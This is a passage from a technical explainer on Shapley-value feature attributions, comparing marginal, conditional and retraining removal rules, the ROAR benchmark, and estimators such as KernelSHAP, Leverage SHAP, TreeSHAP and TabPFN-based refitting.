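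Frye and colleagues' experiment on outliers is stronger evidence, because the correct explanation doesn't come from either rule's formula. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features read the opposite value, which made the point an outlier. An isolation forest identified every outlier, and they counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest shares. The marginal rule was wrong a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds with the most. The conditional rule was wrong far less often. Combining values from points with different hidden values creates new outliers, so the marginal rule compared each real outlier with many artificial ones. The conditional rule had an advantage it would lack on real data, because the researchers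 knew the distribution and could sample from it directly.

Frye and colleagues also compared the rules with retraining. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of features. The shares of accuracy from the retrained forests agreed with the conditional shares of the single fitted forest, while the marginal shares differed. This supports using the conditional rule in place of retraining, but the test conditions were favourable. With only ten yes-or-no features, they could estimate the conditional distributions directly from the data. The shares were also averages over everyone in the data, so differences for individual people could have cancelled out.

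### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is better in general. They recommend the marginal rule for explaining a particular model and the conditional rule for learning about the process that produced the data, and give an experiment for each.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by their marginal shares and by their conditional shares, then set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time and recorded the change in the predicted log-odds of default. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. As they point out, this is expected, because a feature's marginal share in a linear model is exactly the amount by which the output changes when the feature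 moves to its average. The experiment shows what marginal shares are useful for, but its design made them almost certain to do better than conditional shares.

The second experiment used gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. If the lasso drops one of the 40 and keeps a correlated gene instead, the marginal rule gives the dropped gene no credit. The conditional rule spreads credit across correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40.

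An elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, did about as well with the marginal rule. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional rule took six hours. Changing the model was therefore a practical alternative to changing the removal rule for this purpose.

Their simplest simulation shows how the spreading works. The model is $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, each feature is standard normal, and the instance is (1,1,1). With independent features, the shares are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional shares become 1, $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the shares of features 2 and 3 both approach 2.5, and they would also become equal with any other coefficients. The marginal shares stay at 1, 2 and 3.

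Few recent experiments seem to apply several rules to the same model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares marginal and conditional shares from SHAP's tool for linear models on four prediction tasks from US census data. It uses the shares as inputs to a fairness test called the Equal Treatment Inspector and compares the test's AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates two groups. This can show which shares are better for detecting unequal treatment, but not which are closer to the results of retraining. Confusion over terminology also leads the paper to list Frye and colleagues as supporters of the interventional rule, which they oppose.

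### Many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi trace the dispute to the uniqueness theorem. In their view, there are so many possible value functions that the theorem gives no meaningful reason to choose any particular explanation. They also describe several odd results of the conditional rule besides its giving credit to an unused feature.

One example is the model $f(x,y)=100x+y$, which increases with both inputs, on data where (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. For the instance (1,0), the conditional share of $y$ is about 16. Raising $y$ to 1 raises the output, yet the share of $y$ falls to about −8. This happens because $y=0$ guarantees $x=1$ in these data, and $x$ has a much larger effect on the output. A reader who took the shares to describe the function would wrongly think that $y$ lowers the output, but they would be reasonable to someone interested in what $y$ indicates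 about the case.

Estimating the conditional average from exact matches in the data causes another problem. If every value of every feature is unique, knowing any single feature identifies the row, so all the features get equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi's linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, yet adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten equal shares. This objection applies to exact matching, not to the Gaussian and regression estimates of the conditional average described in the previous section.

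They also claim that conditional shares are not additive, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its shares needn't be the sums of theirs. But their example changes the list of features. They explain $y^2$ with only $y$ as a feature and $x$ with only $x$, then explain the sum with both. If both features are listed throughout, the shares do add up, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages. The example shows instead that the shares depend on which features are listed.

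### Objections to both rules

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) develop that point in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They call the choice between the rules a "catch-22" because the conditional rule needs extra modelling, while the other needs implausible inputs. The conditional rule also makes the shares depend on redundant columns.

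In our example, if we add an exact copy of feature 2 to the data and keep $f(x)=x_1$, the conditional share of feature 1 falls from 0.30 to 0.23. Feature 2 and its copy get 0.13 each, or 0.27 together instead of 0.20, although neither the model nor the information in the data has changed. Optimal retraining gives the same result, so the objection applies to it too. The marginal shares stay at 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2 and its copy. With conditional shares or optimal retraining, including a duplicate of a sensitive feature could therefore change the finding of a fairness audit.

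Kumar and colleagues raise a further objection, which applies even when the features are independent and the two rules agree. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, all of them get the same share. With $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0.1$, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. They consider this uninformative because one value is far larger than the other. The equal split seems defensible, since setting either feature to its average makes the product zero.

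Two papers make a related objection using a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

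SHAP can give credit to an irrelevant feature, as it does for a model that returns 1 when both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. For the instance (0,1), the first input alone guarantees an output of 0, so the second is irrelevant. Yet if all four input pairs are equally common, the marginal, conditional and optimal retraining rules all give the first input −3/8 and the second 1/8. The second input gets credit because, before we know the first, learning that the second is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely. Shapley values average over such states of partial knowledge, while the logical definition of relevance depends only on which inputs are enough to fix the output. SHAP is therefore unsuitable for finding those inputs, whichever removal rule it uses.

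Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people use the shares well. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. They also cite Weerts and colleagues, who found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

### Testing explanations by retraining

Because researchers disagree about the target, some have looked for a test that doesn't depend on a value function. The best-known attempt is remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed for image classifiers. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) The test has four steps.

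1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed percentage of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method scores.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network had an accuracy of 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop to 0.5% therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, not from lost information.

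Three common methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than random rankings, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues did not test SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on CIFAR-10, a data set of small images. Accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, which put DeepSHAP in the weaker group.

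That score is weak evidence against DeepSHAP as an explanation of the original network, because ROAR measures how much information about the label remains for a new network. Suppose that in our two-feature data the algorithm happened to return $f(x)=x_2$, which is right 90% of the time. An explanation that picks feature 2 is correct. But if we remove feature 2 and retrain, the new model uses feature 1 and is right every time. If we remove feature 1 instead, the retrained model is right 90% of the time. ROAR therefore gives a better score to an explanation that picks feature 1, which the original model doesn't use. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained, and that accuracy may not fall until all copies of redundant information are removed.

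Later work found that the shape of the removed region also affects the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from photographs of birds without using a model to choose them. The retrained accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Blurring an explanation can't add information about the model, but it makes the top-ranked pixels clump together, so it should still improve the score. It did so in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing operation did so in 74. The counts were 78 and 76 for ROAD, a later variant designed to correct other faults in ROAR. Song and colleagues recommend keeping the benchmark but reporting how blurred each explanation is alongside its score.

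### Choosing a rule for a purpose

An auditor has to examine the model that made the decisions, which rules out retraining. The marginal rule is the natural choice for finding out whether that model uses the sex field. However, Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real rows but not on the artificial rows that SHAP generates, so an auditor who doesn't trust the developer should compute conditional shares as well.

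A gap between marginal and conditional shares can show that a model's outputs are related to a feature it doesn't use. In our example with $f(x)=x_1$, the model doesn't use feature 2, which has a marginal share of 0 but a conditional share of 0.2. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in health-survey data on about 25,000 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from four features. Body mass index was not one of them, but it still received a conditional share because it was correlated with the features the model did use. The researchers suggest using this effect to detect stand-ins for a sensitive feature, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can find them too.

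A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change also needs an explanation of the model in use, but none of the rules gives shares that can be read as advice. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with $x=1$ scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the input's share is 2. That score is the maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it, even though the large positive share suggests that raising $x$ would help. Running the model on the proposed change is safer.

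Retraining is the most direct way to learn about the data, but it requires many training runs, and random variation between them affects the results. The conditional rule is a reasonable substitute when the fitted model is accurate and someone has checked the estimates of the conditional average. Neither method identifies causes. In our example, both give feature 2 a share of 0.2, although the label depends only on feature 1.

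Deciding which measurements to collect also calls for retraining, because dropping a feature means using a new model. For this decision, the accuracies of the retrained models are more useful than the Shapley values computed from them. In our example, optimal models explain all the variation in the label with feature 1 alone, 64% with feature 2 alone, and all of it with both. The Shapley values are 68% for feature 1 and 32% for feature 2, yet anyone who already collects feature 1 can drop feature 2 without losing accuracy. If feature 1 is an expensive laboratory test and feature 2 is a cheap question, the comparison that matters is between the 100% explained with the test and the 64% explained with the question alone, not between the Shapley values.

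## Evaluating a sample of subsets instead of all of them

A removal rule determines the value of each subset, but there are $2^n$ subsets to evaluate. Suppose one run of the fitted model takes a millisecond. With 30 features, the baseline rule, which needs only one run per subset, would take more than 12 days to explain one prediction. The marginal rule with 100 background rows would take more than three years. Software therefore usually evaluates a sample of the subsets and estimates the Shapley values from that sample.

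More evaluations reduce the sampling error but not the error from a mismatch between removal rules. In the earlier two-feature example with the model $f(x)=x_1$, feature 1 has a share of 0.5 under the marginal rule and 0.3 under retraining. Switching feature 1 from a random row's value to 1 changes the output by 0 or 1, with equal probability. The average of these changes has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.005 with 10,000. As an estimate of the retraining share, however, the average is typically off by 0.206 with 100 samples and 0.200 with 10,000.

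### One order and one row at a time

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's alternative to retraining estimates one feature's share at a time. For feature $i$, it repeats these steps.

1. Put all the features in a random order.
2. Draw a random instance to supply substitute values.
3. Build an input with the applicant's values for the features before $i$ in the order, and the drawn instance's values for $i$ and the features after it.
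4. Run the model on this input, then switch feature $i$ to the applicant's value and run the model again.
5. Record the change in the output.

The estimate is the average of the recorded changes. In step 2, Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave every combination of values the same chance of being drawn. Drawing a row of background data instead gives the marginal rule.

In the linear model from the section on switching features off, our applicant earns 65,000 dollars, owes 30,000 and has been in the job for nine years. In one draw, the random order is debt, income, years, and the drawn person earns 50,000 dollars, owes 5,000 and has been in the job for two years. To sample the effect of income, we use the applicant's debt and the other person's two years in the job. The score is 0.48 with the other person's income and 0.63 with the applicant's, a change of 0.15. The average change over many draws approaches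 income's share of 0.25.

A single background row gives a very rough estimate of any one $v(S)$, but the result is still unbiased because the expected change over all orders and rows is exactly the Shapley value. The method can therefore use two model runs per sample instead of the 200 needed to average over 100 background rows for each of the two subsets.

How many samples this requires depends on how much the changes vary. If the model returns a probability, each change lies between −1 and 1, so its variance $\sigma^2$ is at most 1. The average of $m$ changes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt m$, and for large $m$ it falls within 2.576 standard errors of the true share 99% of the time. To keep the error below 0.01, we need

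$$\frac{2.576\,\sigma}{\sqrt m}\le 0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\left(\frac{2.576}{0.01}\right)^2\sigma^2\approx 66{,}400\,\sigma^2.$$

Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a worst case of about 65,000 samples per feature, regardless of the number of features. With 30 features and two model runs per sample, that is about four million runs, or just over an hour at a millisecond each.

The variance reaches 1 only if the feature raises the output from 0 to 1 half the time and lowers it from 1 to 0 the other half. Across 23 data sets and eight types of classifier, the largest variance for any feature was 0.44, which requires about 29,000 samples. On the cancer records from Ljubljana, the largest was 0.16, which requires about 10,600. On small artificial data sets, where the researchers could compute the exact shares, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error.

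Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured running times on an ordinary laptop, with the 0.01 error target. Explanations were almost instant for data sets with few features and took less than a minute for most of the larger ones. Explaining two slower classifiers, a neural network and a boosted naive Bayes model, took longer on some data sets. The method remained impractical for the heart-rhythm data, which has 279 features, and a single explanation of the boosted model took more than an hour. They consider the method less suitable for data with several hundred features, and add that people would struggle to understand such a long explanation anyway.

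A common variant uses each order to estimate every feature's share. It starts from the drawn person's row and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording the change at each step. With 30 features, this takes 31 model runs instead of 60. The changes also add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the drawn person's, so the estimated shares have the correct total, which shares estimated separately generally don't.

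Estimating each feature separately lets the software spend more samples on features whose effects vary. Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on tree models with 10, 79 and 280 features. Separate estimates with this adaptive sampling were among the fastest to converge with 280 features, but not with 10 or 79. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest data set slowed convergence, but least for the adaptive methods, probably because they spend few samples on features that have no effect.

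### KernelSHAP turns the average into a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, estimates all the shares together. It treats each subset as a row of data. The inputs are the ones and zeros that mark which features are known, and the outcome is $v(S)$. It then fits the linear function $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_iz'_i$ by weighted least squares, with the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

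for a subset of $s$ features. Here $\binom ns$ is the number of subsets of that size. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Economists had found an equivalent formulation in 1988.

With four features, the weights are as follows.

| Features known | Subsets | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | – |
| 1 | 4 | 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4 | 1 |
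| 2 | 6 | 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | infinite | – |

The difference grows with the number of features. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Very small and very large subsets show most clearly what a single feature does, either alone or when all the others are known. There are also few of them, and because the Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, each one gets a larger share.

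The two infinite weights force the regression to fit the empty and full subsets exactly, so $\phi_0$ equals $v(\varnothing)$ and the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Software can't use infinite weights, so it builds these two conditions into the equation. In the lender's example, $\phi_0$ is 0.50 and the shares must add up to 0.20. The software can replace the share for years in the job with 0.20 minus the other two shares, and estimate only those two.

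We can check this with the retrained lending models. With three features, all six subsets other than the empty and full ones have the same weight. The regression gives shares of 0.25, −0.10 and 0.05, exactly matching the Shapley formula, even though its linear function doesn't fit the subset values exactly. For income alone, it predicts 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, while the actual value is 0.74, and it misses the other five values by 0.01 or 0.02.

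With only a sample of the subsets, these misses do cause errors, because the result depends on which subsets are sampled. The errors tend to be larger the further $v$ is from a linear function. But every evaluation helps to estimate every feature's share, while each recorded change in the permutation method helps to estimate only one. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than the older sampling method for similar accuracy. They tested it on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. The advantage was greatest when they added a penalty that favours explanations with few features.

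Basic KernelSHAP draws subsets with probability proportional to the kernel weight. With 30 features and 2,000 draws, about 520 would go to the 60 subsets that contain one feature or all but one. Most of those draws would be repeats, so the SHAP software evaluates every subset of a given size once if the evaluation limit allows, and uses the remaining evaluations for other sizes.

KernelSHAP works with any removal rule. The value of each sampled subset can come from substitute inputs, an estimate of the conditional average, or a model retrained on that subset. Retraining takes one training run per sampled subset. SPVIM, described earlier, uses the same regression.

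### Why evaluating a subset with its complement helps

KernelSHAP is much more accurate when it evaluates each sampled subset along with its complement, the set of all the other features. Researchers used this paired sampling for years before they could explain in general why it worked so well.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, start by splitting the value function into two parts:

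$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}2.$$

The even part has the same value for a subset and its complement, and it has no effect on the Shapley values. Let $S$ be a subset without feature $i$, and let $T$ contain all the features outside $S$ except $i$. The complement of $T$ is $S\cup\{i\}$, and the complement of $T\cup\{i\}$ is $S$. Adding $i$ to $T$ therefore changes the even part by the opposite of the change from adding $i$ to $S$. Both changes have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so they cancel.

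Evaluating a subset and its complement gives the odd part exactly. In the lender's table, the value is 0.74 for income alone and 0.44 for debt and years together, so the odd part for income alone is half the difference, 0.15. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues prove that pairing makes the regression fit the odd and even parts separately, so errors in fitting the even part no longer affect the shares. In the experiments in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size tested.

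### Newer estimators

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, also changes how the software chooses subsets. It picks a size from 1 to $n-1$, each with equal probability, and then a random subset of that size. With ten features, it chooses a five-feature subset 11% of the time, while basic KernelSHAP does so 7% of the time. The regression then adjusts its weights for the new probabilities. The method follows from a general result in statistics about which rows most influence a regression.

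Leverage SHAP's accuracy guarantee requires a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee is weaker when a linear function fits $v$ badly, and the errors in the experiments were also larger in that case. On eight data sets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP software's KernelSHAP, which already uses pairing and avoids repeats. With ten evaluations per feature on the Adult census data, for example, the mean squared error relative to the size of the shares was 0.0596 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.0104 for the SHAP software's version and 0.0042 for Leverage SHAP.

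Another approach is to fit something more flexible than a straight line. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add terms for combinations of features, such as one that applies only when both income and debt are known, and divide each combination's coefficient equally among its members. They prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling already gives the same shares as a paired regression that includes all pairs of features, so adding pairs is unnecessary. To do better, PolySHAP needs combinations of three, and there are 4,060 with 30 features and 161,700 with 100. The regression needs at least as many evaluations as terms, so with 60 or more features it can include only a few of the combinations, and the gains are modest.

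Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a tree ensemble to the sampled subsets and compute its Shapley values exactly. *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes that these values can be wrong even after every subset has been evaluated, because the trees may not fit $v$ perfectly. Witter and colleagues therefore add a correction. By the additivity axiom, the Shapley values of $v$ equal those of the trees plus those of the difference between $v$ and the trees' predictions, and they estimate the second part from the sample. The error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP. With few evaluations, though, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP did better.

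OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees only to find the important combinations of features. It then uses those combinations in a regression fitted to the odd part of $v$. The next table gives their results with about 100 evaluations per feature. Each number is a mean squared error divided by that of Leverage SHAP on the same task, so lower is better.

| Estimator | Film reviews (14 features) | Estate (15) | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
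|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 16 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PolySHAP, combinations of up to three | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Trees with correction | 0.40 | 0.04 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.0015 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the study's eight tasks, but its advantage varied greatly. The corrected trees were the best of these methods on the film reviews and by far the worst on the cancer data.

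Many of these benchmarks explain tree models, because their exact Shapley values can be computed even with many features. That may favour estimators that use trees. *Verified SHAP* (2026) provides a check by computing exact values for neural networks on data sets where this had been infeasible. Leverage SHAP again did better than KernelSHAP, but the accuracy of the corrected trees varied widely between data sets, so the evidence for Leverage SHAP on neural networks is more consistent.

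All of these methods ignore the values they have already found when choosing subsets. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of each untested subset and how uncertain that prediction is. At each step, it evaluates the pair of complementary subsets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the shares. An earlier version, ShaplEIG, could take hours or days because it refitted the Gaussian process after every evaluation. ShapleyOG models only the odd part of $v$ and refits less often, which reduced the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634.

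Adaptive sampling makes sense only when each evaluation is slow. When an evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough, ShapleyOG was on average more accurate than the non-adaptive methods for the same total computing time. An evaluation under the marginal rule takes a tenth of a second with 100 background rows and a model that needs a millisecond per run. Retraining usually takes much longer per subset, so adaptive sampling looks well suited to it.

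### TreeSHAP avoids enumerating subsets

Tree ensembles have their own algorithm, TreeSHAP, which works through the leaves of each tree instead of through subsets of features.

| Leaf | Score |
|---|---|
| income up to 60,000 | 0.4 |
| income above 60,000, debt below 20,000 | 0.9 |
| income above 60,000, debt of 20,000 or more | 0.7 |

Our applicant earns 65,000 dollars and owes 30,000, so the score is 0.7. The background is one person who earns 40,000 dollars, owes 10,000, and scores 0.4. The middle leaf requires a high income, which only the applicant has, and a low debt, which only the background person has. A mixed input therefore reaches this leaf only if income comes from the applicant and debt from the background person.

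More generally, suppose that only the applicant passes the tests on $a$ of the features along the path to a leaf, and only the background person passes them on $b$ others. An input reaches the leaf when all $a$ features are known and all $b$ are missing. Adding one of the $a$ features brings the input to the leaf only if the other $a-1$ come before it and the $b$ features come after. In a random order, this has probability $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$, so the feature gets that fraction of the leaf's score. By the same reasoning, each of the $b$ features loses a fraction $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ of the score, because adding it takes the input away from the leaf. If neither person passes the tests on some feature, no mixed input reaches the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing.

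In the example, the first leaf contributes −0.4 to income. The middle leaf contributes 0.45 to income and −0.45 to debt, and the last contributes 0.35 to each. The totals are 0.40 for income and −0.10 for debt, which add up to the 0.3 difference between the two people's scores. The Shapley formula gives the same totals, but TreeSHAP computes them without listing the subsets. Adding a feature that the tree doesn't use would double the number of subsets but wouldn't add to TreeSHAP's computation.

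There are two main versions of TreeSHAP, which use different removal rules.

Interventional TreeSHAP repeats this calculation for each background row and averages the results. It gives exact shares under the marginal rule, or under the baseline rule if the background is a single row, with no error from sampling subsets. Chen and colleagues give its running time as proportional to the size of the trees multiplied by the number of background rows. If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares from the individual trees.

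Path-dependent TreeSHAP approximates the conditional rule without background rows. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the fraction of training rows that went each way. The running time is at most proportional to $LH^2$ for a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $H$. But the branch weights are a poor estimate of the conditional average when a known feature carries information that the tree doesn't use.

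In our two-feature example, the model $f(x)=x_1$ is a tree with one split, and half the training rows go each way. When only feature 2 is known, path-dependent TreeSHAP averages the two branches and gets 0.5, although the correct conditional value is 0.9. It gives the features shares of 0.5 and 0, the same as the marginal rule, while the conditional rule gives 0.3 and 0.2. Running the algorithm on the whole data set wouldn't help, because it ignores the correlation between the two features.

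Neither version computes retraining shares. TreeSHAP can skip enumerating the subsets because the same trees determine the value of every subset, whereas retraining builds different trees for each subset.

### When exact calculation is intractable

For models without such a structure, exact SHAP values can be infeasible to compute even with no retraining. Chen and colleagues note that calculating Shapley values is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves any NP-hard problem quickly on every large input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

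A single artificial neuron is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the model adds up whole-number weights for the features that equal 1, and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. All the applicant's features are 1, and the baseline sets missing features to 0. Income has a weight of 1, the other three features have weights of 3, 5 and 8, and the threshold is 12. Income changes the output only if the other known features add up to exactly 11. The weights 3 and 8 do, so income gets a share of 1/12. If the threshold were 15, income's share would be zero, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 14.

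So to find out whether income's share is zero, we have to determine whether some of the other weights add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. It is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, because a computer can keep a table of the totals it has reached, but it becomes hard with many features and very large weights. A logistic regression with steep enough coefficients behaves almost exactly like this neuron, so exact SHAP values for its probability are also intractable in the worst case. For its log-odds, which are linear in the features, the marginal rule's shares have the simple formula given earlier.

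Musco and Witter point out that even estimating Shapley values to within a given relative error is NP-hard. Such an estimate would have to be zero when the true share is zero and nonzero otherwise, so it could be used to solve the subset-sum problem. This is consistent with the figure of 65,000 samples, which are enough to guarantee an absolute error below 0.01 with high probability. An estimate with that error can't distinguish a share of a billionth from zero, but few users would need it to.

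How hard SHAP values are to compute depends on the distribution of the features as well as the model. Van den Broeck, Lykov, Schleich and Suciu (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that with independent features, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average prediction. One direction follows from efficiency, the property that SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average. Subtracting their sum from the prediction therefore gives the average. That average is easy to compute for linear models and decision trees, but intractable for the probabilities from logistic regression.

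When features are dependent, the conditional rule can be intractable even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for naive Bayes distributions, in which the features are independent once the class is known. They also proved that the calculation is intractable when the distribution is just the rows of a data set. Each new subset changes which rows match the applicant, so the calculation can be hard even if the model is simple. Under the marginal rule, however, interventional TreeSHAP handles a table of background rows efficiently.

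These are worst-case results, and particular models can be easier. *Verified SHAP* computes exact values for neural networks, a class that includes the single neuron above, using the baseline rule with each missing feature set to its mean.

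## Models that need no training run to be refitted

Retraining takes a lot of computation because a conventional learning algorithm has to find new parameters whenever the columns change. TabPFN, a neural network for tables that Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this. Its input contains the whole training table and the rows to predict, and its parameters stay the same for every table. Researchers call this in-context learning and the training table the context. To refit the lender's model without debt, one deletes the debt column from the input and runs the network again.

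### How the network uses a training table

The developers set TabPFN's parameters in advance by training it on artificial tables. The first version used about ten million of them, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024). A random process generates each table's features and labels. The network receives the table plus one extra row without its label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction of that label. Because the tables contain many kinds of relationship, the network learns a general procedure for predicting labels from examples, which also works on real data.

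TabPFN is a transformer, a type of network built on attention, which updates each element of the input with a weighted average of information from other elements. The network computes the weights from the elements themselves. In the first version of TabPFN, each row of the table is one element. The training rows exchange information with one another, while a new row takes information from the training rows but not from other new rows. A single run of the network, called a forward pass, produces the predictions without a separate training step for that table.

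Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the company that develops the model, describes a final step that makes the role of the labels easy to see. For a yes-or-no label, it is essentially

$$p=\sum_k\alpha_k\,y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if past applicant $k$ repaid and 0 if not, and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. A past applicant gets a large weight if the network's representation of them closely matches that of the new applicant. (The network computes several sets of weights and averages the results.) With only four past applicants, the calculation for our applicant might look like this.

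| Past applicant | Repaid | Weight with all three columns | Weight without debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| D | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score is 0.70 with all three columns and 0.78 without the debt column. Applicant C did not repay and had debts similar to our applicant's, so C's weight falls when that column is removed.

The 0.78 is the value for income and years in the job under the retraining rule, with TabPFN as the learning algorithm. Computing it took a second forward pass and no training. TabPFN also largely avoids two difficulties of ordinary retraining, because it doesn't need new settings for each subset and doesn't start from random parameters. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a simulation study, chooses the settings for conventional models once, using all the features, and keeps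 them for every refit to save computation, even though they may not suit models with fewer features. For models like TabPFN, it just removes the omitted feature's column from the context and from the rows to predict.

### When deleting columns costs less than filling them

Rundel and colleagues combined this refitting with KernelSHAP. For each sampled subset, they delete the missing columns and run TabPFN on the rest. They also use it for LOCO. With 30 features, this takes only 31 forward passes, whereas retraining a large transformer 30 times would be infeasible.

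The alternative is to keep the full table as the context and fill the gaps with substitute values, as under the marginal rule. Let $n_{\text{train}}$ be the number of training rows, $n_{\text{inf}}$ the number of predictions to explain, $M$ the number of subsets and $L$ the number of substitute rows for each subset. Rundel and colleagues measure cost by the number of pairs of rows that attention connects, which grows as

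$$\underbrace{n_{\text{train}}^2+n_{\text{train}}\,n_{\text{inf}}\,M\,L}_{\text{substitution}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\bigl(n_{\text{train}}^2+n_{\text{train}}\,n_{\text{inf}}\bigr)M}_{\text{refitting}}.$$

The squared term comes from the training rows exchanging information with one another. Substitution incurs it once, because every filled-in row is just another new row for the same context. Refitting incurs it for every subset, but then has only one new row per prediction instead of $L$. Dividing both costs by $n_{\text{train}}$, we find that refitting is cheaper when

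$$(n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{inf}})M<n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{inf}}ML,\qquad\text{or}\qquad L>1+\Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{inf}}}.$$

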